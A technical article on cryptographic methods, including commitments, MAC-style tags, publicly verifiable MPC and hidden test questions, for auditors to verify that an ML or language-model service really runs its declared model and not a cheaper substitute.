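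Multiplications work too. For each Beaver triple $a$, $b$, $c$, the servers reveal $e = x - a$ and $f = z - b$ as usual, and the outsider calculates

$$\mathrm{Com}(c) \cdot \mathrm{Com}(b)^e \cdot \mathrm{Com}(a)^f \cdot g^{ef},$$

which is a commitment to $c + eb + fa + ef$, and therefore to $xz$. For the weight 7 and the request 6, it is a commitment to 42. The servers then publish the answer and the matching random number, and the outsider checks that they open this commitment. Servers that want the client to accept 30 would need a random number that opens it to 30, and pooling their secrets doesn't help them find one. They can't switch to another program either, because the outsider combines the commitments according to the agreed one.

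The outsider must also check the published $e$ and $f$ against the commitments to $x$, $a$, $z$ and $b$, and needs a proof that the triple is correct.

Following the commitments takes more work than checking one tag, but the servers' workload is moderate. Baum and colleagues put the work in the online phase, which runs once the inputs are known, at about twice that of SPDZ. Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues (2022) built a later protocol of this type that also lets outsiders tell who cheated (public accountability) and can finish without a restart if the number of cheaters stays below a threshold.

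*Homomorphic Secret Sharing with Verifiable Evaluation* (Choudhuri, Goel and colleagues, 2025) adds public verification to HSS for servers that don't communicate. The method guarantees a correct output even if all the servers are malicious, and the check is short enough that a verifier doesn't have to repeat the computation. It converts existing schemes designed for semi-honest servers, provided their error rates are negligible. Li and Zhang mention this work as a promising way to protect their decision trees against collusion, but leave it for future work.

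Gong and colleagues also describe a more general approach, in which the servers jointly produce a zero-knowledge proof that the answer is correct. Neither server knows the numbers the proof is about, so they point to collaborative zero-knowledge proofs, which several servers can generate together while each keeps its own inputs private. Such a proof gives colluding servers no secret to recover. Knowing every share and key makes it easier for them to prove a true statement but doesn't help them prove a false one.

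Privacy cannot get the same protection. Two HSS servers can together compute any program of the allowed kind on the client's encrypted input, and one such program returns the input itself. If the servers run that program and combine their shares of its output, they can read the request, whatever proofs they attach to their answers. Choudhuri and colleagues therefore promise privacy only if at least one server is honest. With their scheme, a patient could be certain that the diagnosis is the tree's correct output even though both clouds had read the health record.

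## Tying the shared weights to the declared model

Publicly verifiable proofs can guarantee a correct output even when the servers collude, but only for whichever model the owner entered. The owner can therefore substitute a cheaper model for the declared one without any server cheating.

Suppose the declared model has two weights, 3 and 2. It multiplies the first number of a request by 3 and the second by 2, then adds the results, so its output for the request (1, 2) is 7. The provider, which also owns the model, gives the servers shares of the weights 5 and 2 instead. Both servers follow the protocol. Numbers wrap around at 101 and the client's key $A$ is 13, as before.

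| | Declared model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9 |
| Tag | 13 × 7 = 91 | 13 × 9 = 117, which wraps to 16 |
| Server 0 returns | 40 and 20 | 38 and 95 |
| Server 1 returns | 47 and 10 | 47 and 10 |
| Client | accepts 7 | accepts 9 |

When server 0 tried to change a 7 into a 9 by itself, it could return 38 and 95 only by guessing the key. Here it gets 38 and 95 by running the computation honestly, because the servers compute the tag from whatever the model outputs. The servers don't collude, and neither can detect the problem, since each sees only random-looking shares of the weights.

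Li and Zhang rule this case out by assuming that the model provider is semi-honest. Simply dropping the assumption wouldn't help, because their security definition would still let the hospital supply the wrong tree. The definition compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted party that takes whatever tree the hospital gives it and a record from the patient, and returns the tree's answer.

The same is true of secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which parties compute on inputs they keep secret from each other. *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that protocols like SPDZ protect privacy against a malicious party but cannot ensure that the computation uses the claimed model. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Bell and colleagues) compares the problem to two millionaires who use MPC to find out who is richer. The protocol hides their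 fortunes but can't stop either of them from lying about how much they have.

### Checking the shares against a commitment

To fix this, the owner publishes a commitment to the weights. When it enters the weights into the computation, it proves that the shares match the commitment.

Tying the shared tree to the declared model could take very little extra work in Li and Zhang's protocol, although they don't propose it. Both clouds receive the same ciphertexts of the tree, and if the keys are sound, each ciphertext decrypts to only one number. The hospital could publish a hash of all the ciphertexts, a short value that changes if any of them does. An honest cloud would then refuse a tree that doesn't match the hash.

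In protocols like Shark, the servers hold shares of the weights instead of a common ciphertext. The shares are fresh random numbers each time the owner enters the model, so a hash of them can't identify the model. The servers could use the shares to compute a hash of the underlying weights, but this takes a lot of computation. For SHA-3, a standard hash function, Agrawal and colleagues count 35 to 48 AND gates per bit of input, where each AND gate multiplies two secret bits. Hashing a model with 70 billion eight-bit weights would take about 20 trillion AND gates before the servers could answer any requests.

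The Pedersen commitments from the previous section avoid most of this work, because the servers only have to check one random combination of all the weights. But every weight needs its own commitment.

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, present Arc, a framework for auditing machine learning that runs under MPC. It uses one short commitment for the whole model. The owner treats the weights $x_1, \ldots, x_d$ as the coefficients of a polynomial,

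$$g(B) = x_1B + x_2B^2 + \cdots + x_dB^d,$$

and publishes a polynomial commitment to $g$. With this kind of commitment, the owner can later prove what value $g$ takes at a given point without revealing $g$. The check has four steps:

1. The owner picks a random mask $\omega$, commits to it and gives the servers shares of it.
2. The parties draw a random number $\beta$.
3. The servers compute and reveal $\rho = \omega + x_1\beta + x_2\beta^2 + \cdots + x_d\beta^d$, using their shares of the weights and the mask.
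4. The owner proves that the committed polynomial plus the committed mask equals $\rho$ at the point $\beta$.

Since $\beta$ is public, step 3 needs only additions and multiplications by public numbers, and each server can do these on its own shares. The mask keeps $\rho$ from revealing anything about the weights.

Suppose the owner in the example committed to the declared weights, 3 and 2, but gave the servers shares of 5 and 2. Let $\omega$ be 40 and $\beta$ be 10. The committed polynomial plus the mask is 40 + 30 + 200 = 270, which wraps to 68. The servers compute 40 + 50 + 200 = 290, which wraps to 88. To pass, the owner would have to prove that the committed value is 88, which it can't do. Giving the servers a mask that is 20 too small would hide the difference, but the owner has to fix the mask before it knows $\beta$.

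Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so wrong shares from the owner go undetected with probability at most $d/p$. Arc's prime $p$ is about 250 bits long, so this probability is negligible even for 70 billion weights.

### What Arc costs

Lycklama and colleagues measured Arc with three servers and say that every method would have more overhead with two. The table shows how much time each kind of check added to training four models under MPC, with semi-honest servers on a local network. The times include checking the training data and committing to the finished model.

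| Model | Parameters | Training alone | Arc adds | SHA-3 adds | Pedersen adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 2 min | 5 s | 9 min | 9.5 min |
| LeNet (images) | 431,000 | 2 h | 1.3 min | 2.9 h | 22 h |
| AlexNet variant (images) | 3.9 million | 15 h | 4.1 min | 9.8 h | 8 days |
| BERT (text) | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

For a hosted service, the time taken to answer requests matters more, and here Arc looks less efficient. Its checks and commitments take at least ten times as long as answering one request, though that is only a few seconds for the smaller models and a few minutes for BERT. With SHA-3, one request to the AlexNet variant took more than thirty hours when the servers were far apart. Converting shares from 64-bit arithmetic to the prime arithmetic that the commitment needs accounts for between 35% and 66% of Arc's overhead.

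Lycklama and colleagues point out that the servers can keep the checked shares, so the owner would have to pass the check only when it loads the model, not for every request. If the time the check takes grows in proportion to the number of weights, loading a 70-billion-parameter model would take days, which is tolerable for a model that then serves for months.

In Arc, the client's request includes the commitment to the model it wants, and the servers stop if the owner's commitment is different. The client's receipt contains commitments to the training data, the model, the request and the answer, along with signatures from the owner and the servers. The receipt is 720 bytes for a model of any size. A receipt based on SHA-3 is 608 bytes, while one based on Pedersen commitments is 11 gigabytes for BERT.

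The client can later use the receipt to request an audit of that answer, such as to find out which training examples influenced it most. The owner then has to enter the same model again, and if it enters a different one, the audit servers can identify the owner as the party at fault. However, the servers jointly sign the original answer, so Arc still depends on at least one of them being honest.

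### A cheaper check that misses some cheating

Agrawal and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee in return for a simpler check. The owner publishes one hash of the weights for each number in a list. For each request, the client picks a number from the list, the parties compute only that number's hash under MPC, and the client compares the result with the published hash. If the owner switches models, the client catches it only about half the time.

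The owner doesn't know in advance which hash the client will pick, so the hashes can be much simpler than SHA-3. For large inputs, they need only about half an AND gate per bit. In tests, the check ran 60 times faster than SHA-3 and needed 36 times less communication. Making the commitment is slower and can take up to 15 minutes for a million bits, or 125,000 eight-bit weights.

A one-in-two chance of detection may be enough to deter a company that answers many requests and has a reputation to lose. If the client picks a new number for each request, an owner that enters the wrong model for ten requests has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going undetected.

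### Proving that the committed model is accurate

Chen and colleagues use tags as the commitment. Their protocol, Conan, has only one server, which owns the model and may be malicious. The client is the other party to the computation and holds a secret number $\Delta$, which plays the part of $A$. For each weight $x$, the client also holds a random number $K$, and the server holds $x$ and the tag

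$$M = K + \Delta x.$$

If $\Delta$ is 13, $K$ is 20 and the weight is 3, the tag is 59. To switch to 5 later, the server would need the tag 85, which it can't work out without $\Delta$. It is therefore bound to the weight 3 for every later request from this client.

The client then chooses a set of labelled test examples, and the server proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the claimed accuracy on them. The client sends private requests only after this proof, and the server must answer them with the same tagged weights.

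Chen and colleagues tested two small image classifiers, one with two layers and one with seven. On a slow connection, a private request took 11 seconds with the smaller model and 76 seconds with the larger one. The commitment and accuracy proof took less than 75 seconds, but for only a single test image.

Unlike a hash, Conan's accuracy proof shows the client that the committed model meets a minimum accuracy, but it doesn't identify the model. If the declared model scores 90% and the client asks for at least 85%, a smaller model that scores 87% also passes. Each client also has its own $\Delta$ and set of tags, so a server could commit to the declared model with an auditor and to a worse one with everyone else.

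### What a commitment to secret weights proves

If the weights are public, anyone can download them and check that they match the commitment, provided the owner also publishes any random numbers used to make it. If the weights are secret, the commitment proves only that the model hasn't changed since the commitment was published, so a provider that commits from the start to a cheaper model than the one it declares will pass every later check.

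Protocol designers tend to leave this problem to someone else. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) assumes that a commitment to the correct model already exists. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on a trusted registrar, who checks the model's declared structure and the range of its numbers before fixing the commitments. The registrar would notice an 8-billion-parameter model registered as a 70-billion-parameter one, but not an older release registered as a newer one with the same structure. Liang and colleagues state that their protocol guarantees neither correct registration nor the quality of the model.

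An evaluator can link the commitment to the advertised model most directly by receiving the weights, testing them, computing the commitment from the same file and signing it. Lycklama and colleagues describe earlier work on certifying fairness in which a regulator signs a hash of the model. A client who receives an answer with a proof against the signed commitment then knows that the answer came from the model the regulator examined. In Li and Zhang's hospital example, the evaluator would also need the random numbers the hospital used for encryption, so that it could re-encrypt the tree and compare the hashes.

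Evaluators who can only use an API can't vouch that a commitment matches the model they tested, because the provider could let them test one model and ask them to sign a commitment to another. They would have to send their test questions through the secure computation, so that every answer comes from the committed weights. The provider could then include both the commitment and the test results in its declaration. For a secret model, the two together may be the best available definition of "the declared model", since outsiders otherwise have only a name and the company's own description.

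The owner could also deposit the weights with a third party that computes the commitment and keeps a copy. In a later dispute, an auditor could have the deposited model tested against the advertised results. But an owner that wants to cheat can deposit the cheaper model, so the deposit proves little until someone runs those tests. An honest owner may refuse because a second copy of valuable weights increases the risk of theft.

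A test result for one model may not hold for an almost identical one. Agrawal and colleagues changed a single parameter of a model that met a fairness requirement, which made the model more accurate but caused it to fail the requirement. The commitment therefore has to cover every weight, and the provider needs a new commitment and evaluation after each update.

### When the secure version computes something else

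Even if the provider is honest and both models start from the same weights, the model that runs on shares may not give the same answers as the one the provider normally serves.

Decision trees largely avoid this because they only compare numbers. Li and Zhang multiply the features and thresholds by a large constant such as $2^{52}$ and compare the resulting whole numbers, which gives the same outcome.

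Language models compute with fractional numbers, which ordinary processors store in floating-point form, where the precision adapts to the size of the number. Secure computation usually uses fixed-point numbers instead. *EncFormer* (2026), a system for running language models on encrypted data, multiplies each number $r$ by $2^F$ and stores the result as a whole number. With $F = 18$, the weight 0.3 becomes 78,643, which stands for about 0.2999992. If the system rounds down, every positive weight below about 0.0000038 becomes zero.

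Functions that are hard to compute on shares cause larger differences. Softmax, which turns a model's attention scores into proportions, needs the exponential function. According to *SecMoE* (2026), the BumbleBee system replaces $e^x$ with zero when $x$ is below −13 and otherwise uses

$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{64}\right)^{64}.$$

For $x = -1$, this gives 0.365 instead of 0.368. *CryptoGen* (2026) approximates GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with a degree-four polynomial for inputs between −3.2 and 3.2.

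Some systems go further and change the model's design. EncFormer replaces the exponential in softmax with a fifth power, and *SecDTD* (2026) drops some tokens during the computation to save work. Liang and colleagues use a polynomial in place of softmax attention, and note that their proof does not show the new model is as accurate as the original.

Compression can also save time. Chen and colleagues suggest it for speeding up Conan, since calculations on shares are faster when the numbers are shorter. A provider that adopts secure computation to prove it isn't serving a compressed copy may therefore have to compress the model.

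Accuracy often stays about the same after these changes. *FuseFSS* (2026) compared ordinary inference with the fixed-point version on four language tasks, and BERT-base's accuracy changed by at most 0.25 percentage points. But two versions can be equally accurate and still give different answers, because new mistakes and new successes can cancel out. Rounding alone can also make longer texts diverge, so *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares runs of the same weights at different precisions and measures both exact agreement (identical text) and semantic agreement (the same final conclusion).

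An auditor has to decide which differences to allow. The strictest option is for the provider to declare the fixed-point program itself as the model. A valid tag and a matching commitment then confirm exactly what the provider declared, but only if customers also get their answers from that program.

If customers use the ordinary version, the auditor needs a measure of how far it may differ from the secure version. Guo and colleagues define an ideal run of the model at full precision and measure how far an actual run's next-token scores are from the ideal ones. They expect rounding errors to produce a stable and predictable spread of distances, and a substitute or heavily compressed copy to produce clearly larger ones. The auditor could require both versions to stay close to the same ideal run.

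This is again a statistical test, so it can give false alarms and misses, even though the tag check on the secure version is exact. The approximations also make the threshold harder to set. A threshold loose enough to accept a secure version with a rewritten softmax may also accept an undeclared eight-bit copy of the weights.

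## What an auditor who is not the client can verify

Suppose the owner has entered the declared model, both servers have followed the protocol and the client's check has passed. The client then knows that its answer is correct. Handing over its key $A$ and the four numbers the servers returned would not prove this to a regulator, because anyone who knows $A$ can make up numbers that pass the check.

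### Forging a record

In the running example, $A$ is 13 and the true answer is 7. Suppose the client wants to claim that the service answered 9, whose tag is 16. The client picks two random numbers, such as 71 and 5, and presents them as server 0's reply. Server 1's reply must then be 71 + 9 = 80 and 5 + 16 = 21. The regulator subtracts server 0's numbers from server 1's, gets 9 and 16, and finds that the tag matches. Neither server took part, and the numbers don't look suspicious, because genuine shares of 9 would be just as random.

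Cryptographers call this a designated-verifier check, meaning it convinces only the holder of a secret key. A publicly verifiable check needs no secret, so anyone can repeat it.

Even if the auditor chooses $A$ and hides it from the client, a client that forwards the servers' replies can falsify the answer by first multiplying all four numbers by 59. Since 59 × 7 = 413 wraps to 9, the answer changes from 7 to 9, and the tag changes to match.

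| Record | Server 0 | Server 1 | Answer | Tag | 13 × answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 40 and 20 | 47 and 10 | 7 | 91 | 91 |
| Invented by a client who knows $A$ | 71 and 5 | 80 and 21 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Altered by a client who doesn't know $A$ | 37 and 69 | 46 and 85 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

Digital signatures would prevent both forgeries. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. If each server signs its reply together with the request it received, the client can no longer alter the reply or invent one.

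A signed record still doesn't prove the answer is correct. A client could give $A$ to server 0 before the server replies, and server 0 could then sign 38 and 95, which turn the 7 into a 9 with a valid tag. As Li and Zhang put it, "There is no security if the server learns A." The regulator would have to trust that the client kept $A$ secret, which the client cannot prove.

The client can also lie to make two honest servers appear to have cheated. If it says that $A$ was 20, the genuine tag of 91 looks wrong, because 20 × 7 wraps to 39. The signatures therefore have to cover $C_A$, the encrypted key in the request. The client must also reveal the random numbers it used for the encryption, so that others can check which key $C_A$ contains.

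### Four places for the auditor

An outside auditor could take any of four positions. None of them by itself shows which live requests go through the protocol.

| Auditor's position | What it can confirm | Main cost | Whom it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client | answers to its own test requests | the price of the requests | the servers not to collude, and whoever set up the keys |
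| Holder of part of the key | answers to clients who cooperate | taking part in every checked request | the servers not to collude, and whoever set up the keys |
| Operator of one server | that one server is honest on every request it handles | half the computing, constant availability and the provider's consent | whoever set up the keys |
| Reader of public proofs | every answer that comes with a proof | slower servers and more data | no server or client, only the cryptography and its public parameters |

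The auditor can act as an ordinary client. It picks its own $A$, sends test requests and checks the replies. Nobody can fool it with an invented record, because it receives the replies itself. It needs nothing from the provider that other customers don't get. However, readers of its published findings have to trust the auditor to report them honestly.

To check a client's answers, the auditor needs that client's key. If the client gives the auditor a copy of the key $A$ during the session, both of them can forge records, and either can break the check by leaking $A$ to a server.

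Splitting the key between the client and the auditor is safer. Suppose the client picks 5 and the auditor picks 8. Each encrypts its own number and sends it to both servers. The servers add the two ciphertexts to get an encryption of the sum, 13, which neither the client nor the auditor knows yet. The client and the auditor exchange their numbers and check the tag only after both have received the replies directly from the servers. Until then, a client that wanted to help server 0 cheat could pass on only its 5, which reveals nothing about the sum.

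The client and the auditor could each encrypt a number, and the servers could add the two ciphertexts to get an encrypted key that neither of them knows. Li and Zhang don't propose this, but their encryption allows servers to add ciphertexts. The client and the auditor would each have to commit to their ciphertext before seeing the other's. Otherwise the client could subtract the auditor's ciphertext from its own, which would cancel the auditor's number and leave a key that the client knows.

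An auditor who receives both replies also learns the answer. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation*, by Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, mentions a standard remedy. The party that should get the answer, here the client, enters a random number, and the servers add it to the result. If the answer is 7 and the client enters 50, the auditor sees 57 and can check its tag, but can't recover the 7 because only the client knows the 50.

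Even if the key is split between two people, the evidence convinces only those two. A court would have to believe that they did not both give their halves to a server.

**An auditor who runs one of the two servers** knows that its own server isn't colluding with the other, which everyone else has to assume. The auditor also knows which program its server runs and can compare the encrypted model with a published hash. If the provider runs a different program on the other server, the tags won't match.

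In protocols like SPDZ, where the servers do the checking, the auditor sees every failure without seeing the request or the weights. In Li and Zhang's protocol, the auditor would depend on clients to report rejected answers.

Running the second server would be expensive for the auditor, because it would need roughly as much computing power as the provider's own server. It would also have to be available all the time, because one server's share is useless without the other's, so an outage at the auditor would stop the service. The provider would have to agree to this, give the auditor its share of the model and send it every request. A provider that dislikes the auditor's findings could end the arrangement, unless a contract or a law prevents it.

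The second server can do much less work when the computation is only a sum. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) presents such a protocol for adding up data from many users. Each user hides a long list of numbers behind a mask generated from a short secret seed. The user sends the masked list to the main server and the seed to the second server, which only adds up the seeds. The sum of the seeds lets the main server remove the combined mask and read the total, but not any one user's numbers.

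In the basic version, the second server's work doesn't depend on the length of the lists, so a laptop is enough. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou argue that this also makes it more plausible that the two servers don't collude. An audit organisation could easily afford such a server. But a language model also multiplies and compares secret numbers, and adding up seeds doesn't help with that.

An auditor who only reads public proofs needs no key, server or test account. With a publicly auditable protocol, such as the one by Choudhuri and colleagues, this auditor can check an answer even if every server cheated. A court can repeat the check years later without trusting the auditor who did it first.

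The proof has to refer to the commitment for the declared model, and someone must have generated the public parameters behind the commitments honestly. Proofs also add work for the servers, and the provider has to agree to produce them.

### Who caused a failed check

A failed tag check doesn't show which server cheated, and neither may have. A memory chip might have flipped a bit, the two clouds might have been running different versions of the software, or one of the rare errors in HSS evaluation might have occurred. In Li and Zhang's security definition, the client receives only a symbol for "no answer". Since only the client can check the tag, the client could also be lying about the rejection, perhaps to get a refund.

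Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou describe a similar problem in Elsa, an earlier two-server protocol for adding up users' data. When a consistency check fails, the honest server can't tell whether a user sent bad data or the other server falsely reported a failure. A malicious server can therefore stop the computation repeatedly while the users are blamed. In the versions of *TAPAS* that protect against malicious servers, the parties sign what they have received before the servers add anything up, so a party leaves evidence if it later departs from what it signed.

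When the servers don't communicate, an auditor could settle most disputes by rerunning one server's work. Server 0's reply depends only on its evaluation key, its program and the ciphertexts it received. An auditor with the key and a signed copy of the request and the reply can repeat the computation and compare the results. Server 0 is at fault if they differ, and server 1 becomes the suspect if they match. The auditor would learn nothing about the request or the model, because one evaluation key isn't enough to decrypt them. Li and Zhang's protocol doesn't include this procedure, and server 0 would need to show that it handed over the right key.

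In the protocol of Rivinius and colleagues, everyone can see a commitment to each server's share from the start and can update it as the computation proceeds. In the example, the public would hold commitments to server 0's 40 and server 1's 47. If server 0 publishes 38, anyone can see that it cheated, because 38 doesn't open its commitment, while server 1's 47 does open the other one.

The judge is an algorithm that reads the public record and returns the result and a list of servers that cheated. The list never includes a server that followed the protocol, and any result the judge returns is correct, even if all the servers are malicious.

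A test of the protocol used three servers and a small neural network that needs about 118,000 multiplications. The phase that runs once the inputs are known took 20 times as long as in plain SPDZ with no network delay, and 11 times as long with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Each server's communication in that phase rose from 3.6 to 17.5 megabytes per request. These figures are averages over a batch of 32,768 requests, so a single request would be less efficient.

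If there are more than two servers, the honest ones can also finish the computation without the cheater. With only two, the client would lose its privacy, because a server that could finish alone would have enough information to read the request.

*Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. It adds a third party that checks accusations against the commitments and then releases a key with which the honest servers recover the cheater's share. The protocol relies on this party to follow it. The computation can continue when up to $n - 2$ of $n$ servers cheat. A two-server service can identify the cheater but then has to stop, because recovering the cheater's share would give the honest server both shares.

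Accountability takes less computation than it did in 2022. *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rivinius, 2025) presents a protocol for clients who outsource a computation. The client only has to evaluate a pseudorandom function a few times for each input, and verification takes the servers a few nanoseconds per operation. When the task is to add up users' data, the protocol is up to 18% faster than SPDZ once the inputs are known.

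These protocols show which server sent a wrong message, but not why. A faulty memory chip and a deliberate lie can produce the same wrong number. To show intent, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the operator's logs or a pattern of errors that saves the operator money.

### What a regulator can demand

A 2023 blog post, *Are PETs and Algorithmetic Accountability at loggerheads?*, points out that holding someone accountable for a model seems to require insight into it, which secure computation is designed to prevent. (PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies, such as secure computation.) A regulator with legal powers can avoid the problem by inspecting the model directly.

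In the EU, the European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the AI Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks. A customer's suspicion that it is receiving a compressed copy is not in itself a reason for an evaluation, and the powers do not cover a hospital's decision tree, because it is not a general-purpose model.

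*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. An inspector could therefore hash the weights on a serving machine and compare the result with the published commitment, without using any shares or tags. This would show what that machine had loaded at the time of the inspection.

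The Commission can also make the provider stop logging the Commission's access, so the provider can't study the test questions afterwards. The provider would still know that an evaluation was under way, because it has to grant access.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. When it assesses their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that a provider pays to run the second server would have such a contract, which could count against its independence.

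A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies to incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers technical talks with providers and holds these powers in reserve.

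Electronic documents sent to the Commission need a qualified electronic signature, a type regulated by EU law. If the Commission can't verify the signature, it treats the document as not received. A tag could not replace such a signature, since the client who checks a tag could also have produced it. If a provider signs a statement that it serves the model behind a certain commitment, the Commission can prove who made the statement but still has to find out whether the statement is true.

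A consumer group or an insurer has none of these powers. It can buy access like any other customer, or try to negotiate a contract that lets it run a server or requires the provider to publish proofs.

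## Whether the check covers the requests that users send

A valid tag confirms only the answer it comes with. Suppose a provider runs an ordinary API for its customers and a separate two-server service for auditors. An auditor sends 300 requests to the two-server service, and every answer has a valid tag and comes from the committed weights. The auditor still learns nothing about the ordinary API, where the provider can run any model it likes. The provider knows which requests will be checked because they arrive at a different address.

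The problem would disappear if every customer checked every answer, and systems such as *Maverick* (2026) are designed to reduce the overhead of checking enough to make that practical. Otherwise, the auditor has to judge all requests from a sample.

### How large the sample has to be

If the provider substitutes another model for a share $r$ of answers, a randomly chosen check misses the substitution with probability $1 - r$. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent checks finds it is

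$$1 - (1 - r)^n.$$

For $r = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is about 95%.

| Share of answers substituted | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost certain | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.03% | 9% | about 10,000 |

The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks are as informative about a service with a billion requests a day as about one with a million.

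The formula assumes that a check always detects a substituted answer. If it does so only with probability $d$, $r$ becomes $r \cdot d$. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check catches 1% of the bad answers, so the auditor again needs about 3,000 checks. Their own statistical check caught 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model, but only 1% to 10% of answers from an eight-bit copy. A tag combined with a commitment to the weights catches practically every substituted answer, so 29 checks would be enough if the auditor could apply them to randomly chosen live requests.

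The checks also have to be independent, which is not easy to ensure on real services. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug in August 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. On Google's cloud, the rate stayed below 0.0004%, so 300 checks there would almost certainly have found nothing. The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

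A provider could use the same mechanism to cheat. If it gave the cheaper model to one account in a hundred, an auditor would have a 1% chance of noticing after sending 300 requests from a single account, but a 95% chance after sending one request from each of 300 accounts. The auditor therefore has to spread its checks over accounts, times and cloud platforms.

Above all, the provider must not be able to tell which requests the auditor will check. Auditors who rely on outputs alone try to make their requests look like those of ordinary users, but the provider can still read everything they send.

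### Test questions that the servers can't read

In a two-server protocol, each server sees only random-looking shares or ciphertexts, so it can't distinguish a test question from a patient's record. If ordinary users and auditors use the same service, the provider can't reserve the declared model for questions that look like a test.

Such test questions can also catch cheating that tags miss. Suppose the declared model has the single weight 7, but the owner has entered a 5. A client sends the request 2, already knowing that the right answer is 14. The servers return 10 with a valid tag, so the client knows that something is wrong. The same test works if the weights are right but both servers run the same altered program, provided that they don't pool their secrets. Someone has to work out the right answers beforehand, either from published weights or with a trusted copy of a secret model.

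Even when a request is split into shares, a server may still see its length, time, account and network address. If auditors always send 20-token questions from the same address at night, a server that sees these details can pick out their requests without reading them.

The servers can also use a test question without reading it. Let both servers run a program that computes a hidden number $c$, which is 1 if the request $x$ is 2 and 0 otherwise, and then returns

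$$14c + 5x(1 - c).$$

A request of 2 gets the correct answer, 14, but a request of 6 gets 30 instead of 42. The servers calculate all of this on shares and never learn whether $c$ was 1. A provider could do the same with a table of a few thousand known test questions, which might cost far less than running a large model. So the test questions should be new, or come from a set too large for such a table. An honest second server would also stop this trick, because the tags wouldn't match.

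### Shuffling known answers into a batch

Dong, Weng and colleagues turned hidden test questions into a complete protocol in *Fusion* (2022), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023. In Fusion, the client and the model's owner compute together, without a pair of independent servers. The protocol they use to compute is secure only if the owner is semi-honest, so Fusion adds a way to catch an owner that cheats.

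The client makes $B$ copies of each of its $R$ questions. It adds $T$ public examples with known answers, such as labelled images, and shuffles everything. When the results come back, the client checks that the model is accurate enough on the public examples and that all copies of each question got the same answer.

With two questions, two copies of each and two public examples, the owner receives six inputs that it can't tell apart. To falsify one answer without being caught, it has to change exactly the two copies of one question. There are 15 possible pairs among six inputs, and only two of them are copies of the same question, so the owner succeeds with probability 2/15, or 13%. In general, if $T$ is at least as large as $B$, the probability is at most

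$$\frac{R}{\binom{RB+T}{B}}.$$

For eight questions with eight copies each and 100 public examples, this probability is less than one in a trillion, but the client needs 164 computations to get eight answers. Larger batches need fewer computations per answer. With 512 questions, five copies of each are enough, so each answer takes about five computations. Dong and colleagues tested ResNet50, an image classifier, on a connection with a 40-millisecond delay. Each answer took 34 minutes in a batch of eight and 8.7 minutes in a batch of 512.

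Fusion stops an owner from using a good model for some inputs and a bad one for others, but the owner can still use a cheaper model for the whole batch if it is accurate enough. With 100 public examples, the measured accuracy typically differed from the true accuracy by about two percentage points, so the client has to set the threshold with some tolerance. An eight-bit copy of the model that loses half a percentage point of accuracy would probably pass. An owner could also train a cheap model on the public examples until it gets them right. Language models that choose words at random would give different answers to copies of the same input even if the owner were honest, unless the parties fixed the randomness.

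### Test tokens inside the user's own request

A client can hide a test in each real request instead of sending separate test questions. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to do this when the servers can't read the request. The paper assumes that the model's weights are public.

In their first protocol, a trusted party runs the declared model on many short sequences of tokens and publishes its logits, the raw scores that the model gives to every possible next token. The client then does the following:

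1. It picks one of these sequences at random, usually three tokens long, and inserts the tokens at random positions in its prompt.
2. It sets the attention mask, a table of which tokens can influence which others, so that the test tokens and the real prompt don't affect each other.
3. It sends the prompt and the mask in encrypted or secret-shared form.
4. It compares the logits at the test positions with the published ones.

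The comparison is sensitive to small changes in the model. Pal and colleagues added up the differences between all the scores at the three positions. Honest runs of the same model with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9. The smallest total was 3,499 for an eight-bit copy and 471 for a model given one further training step. They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20.

They made these comparisons in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, though. The Llama models they tested have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so an average shift of 0.0001 per score would add up to 38 and fail the test. Fixed-point numbers and approximated functions could easily shift the scores that much. The trusted party would therefore have to compute the published scores with the exact program that runs on shares.

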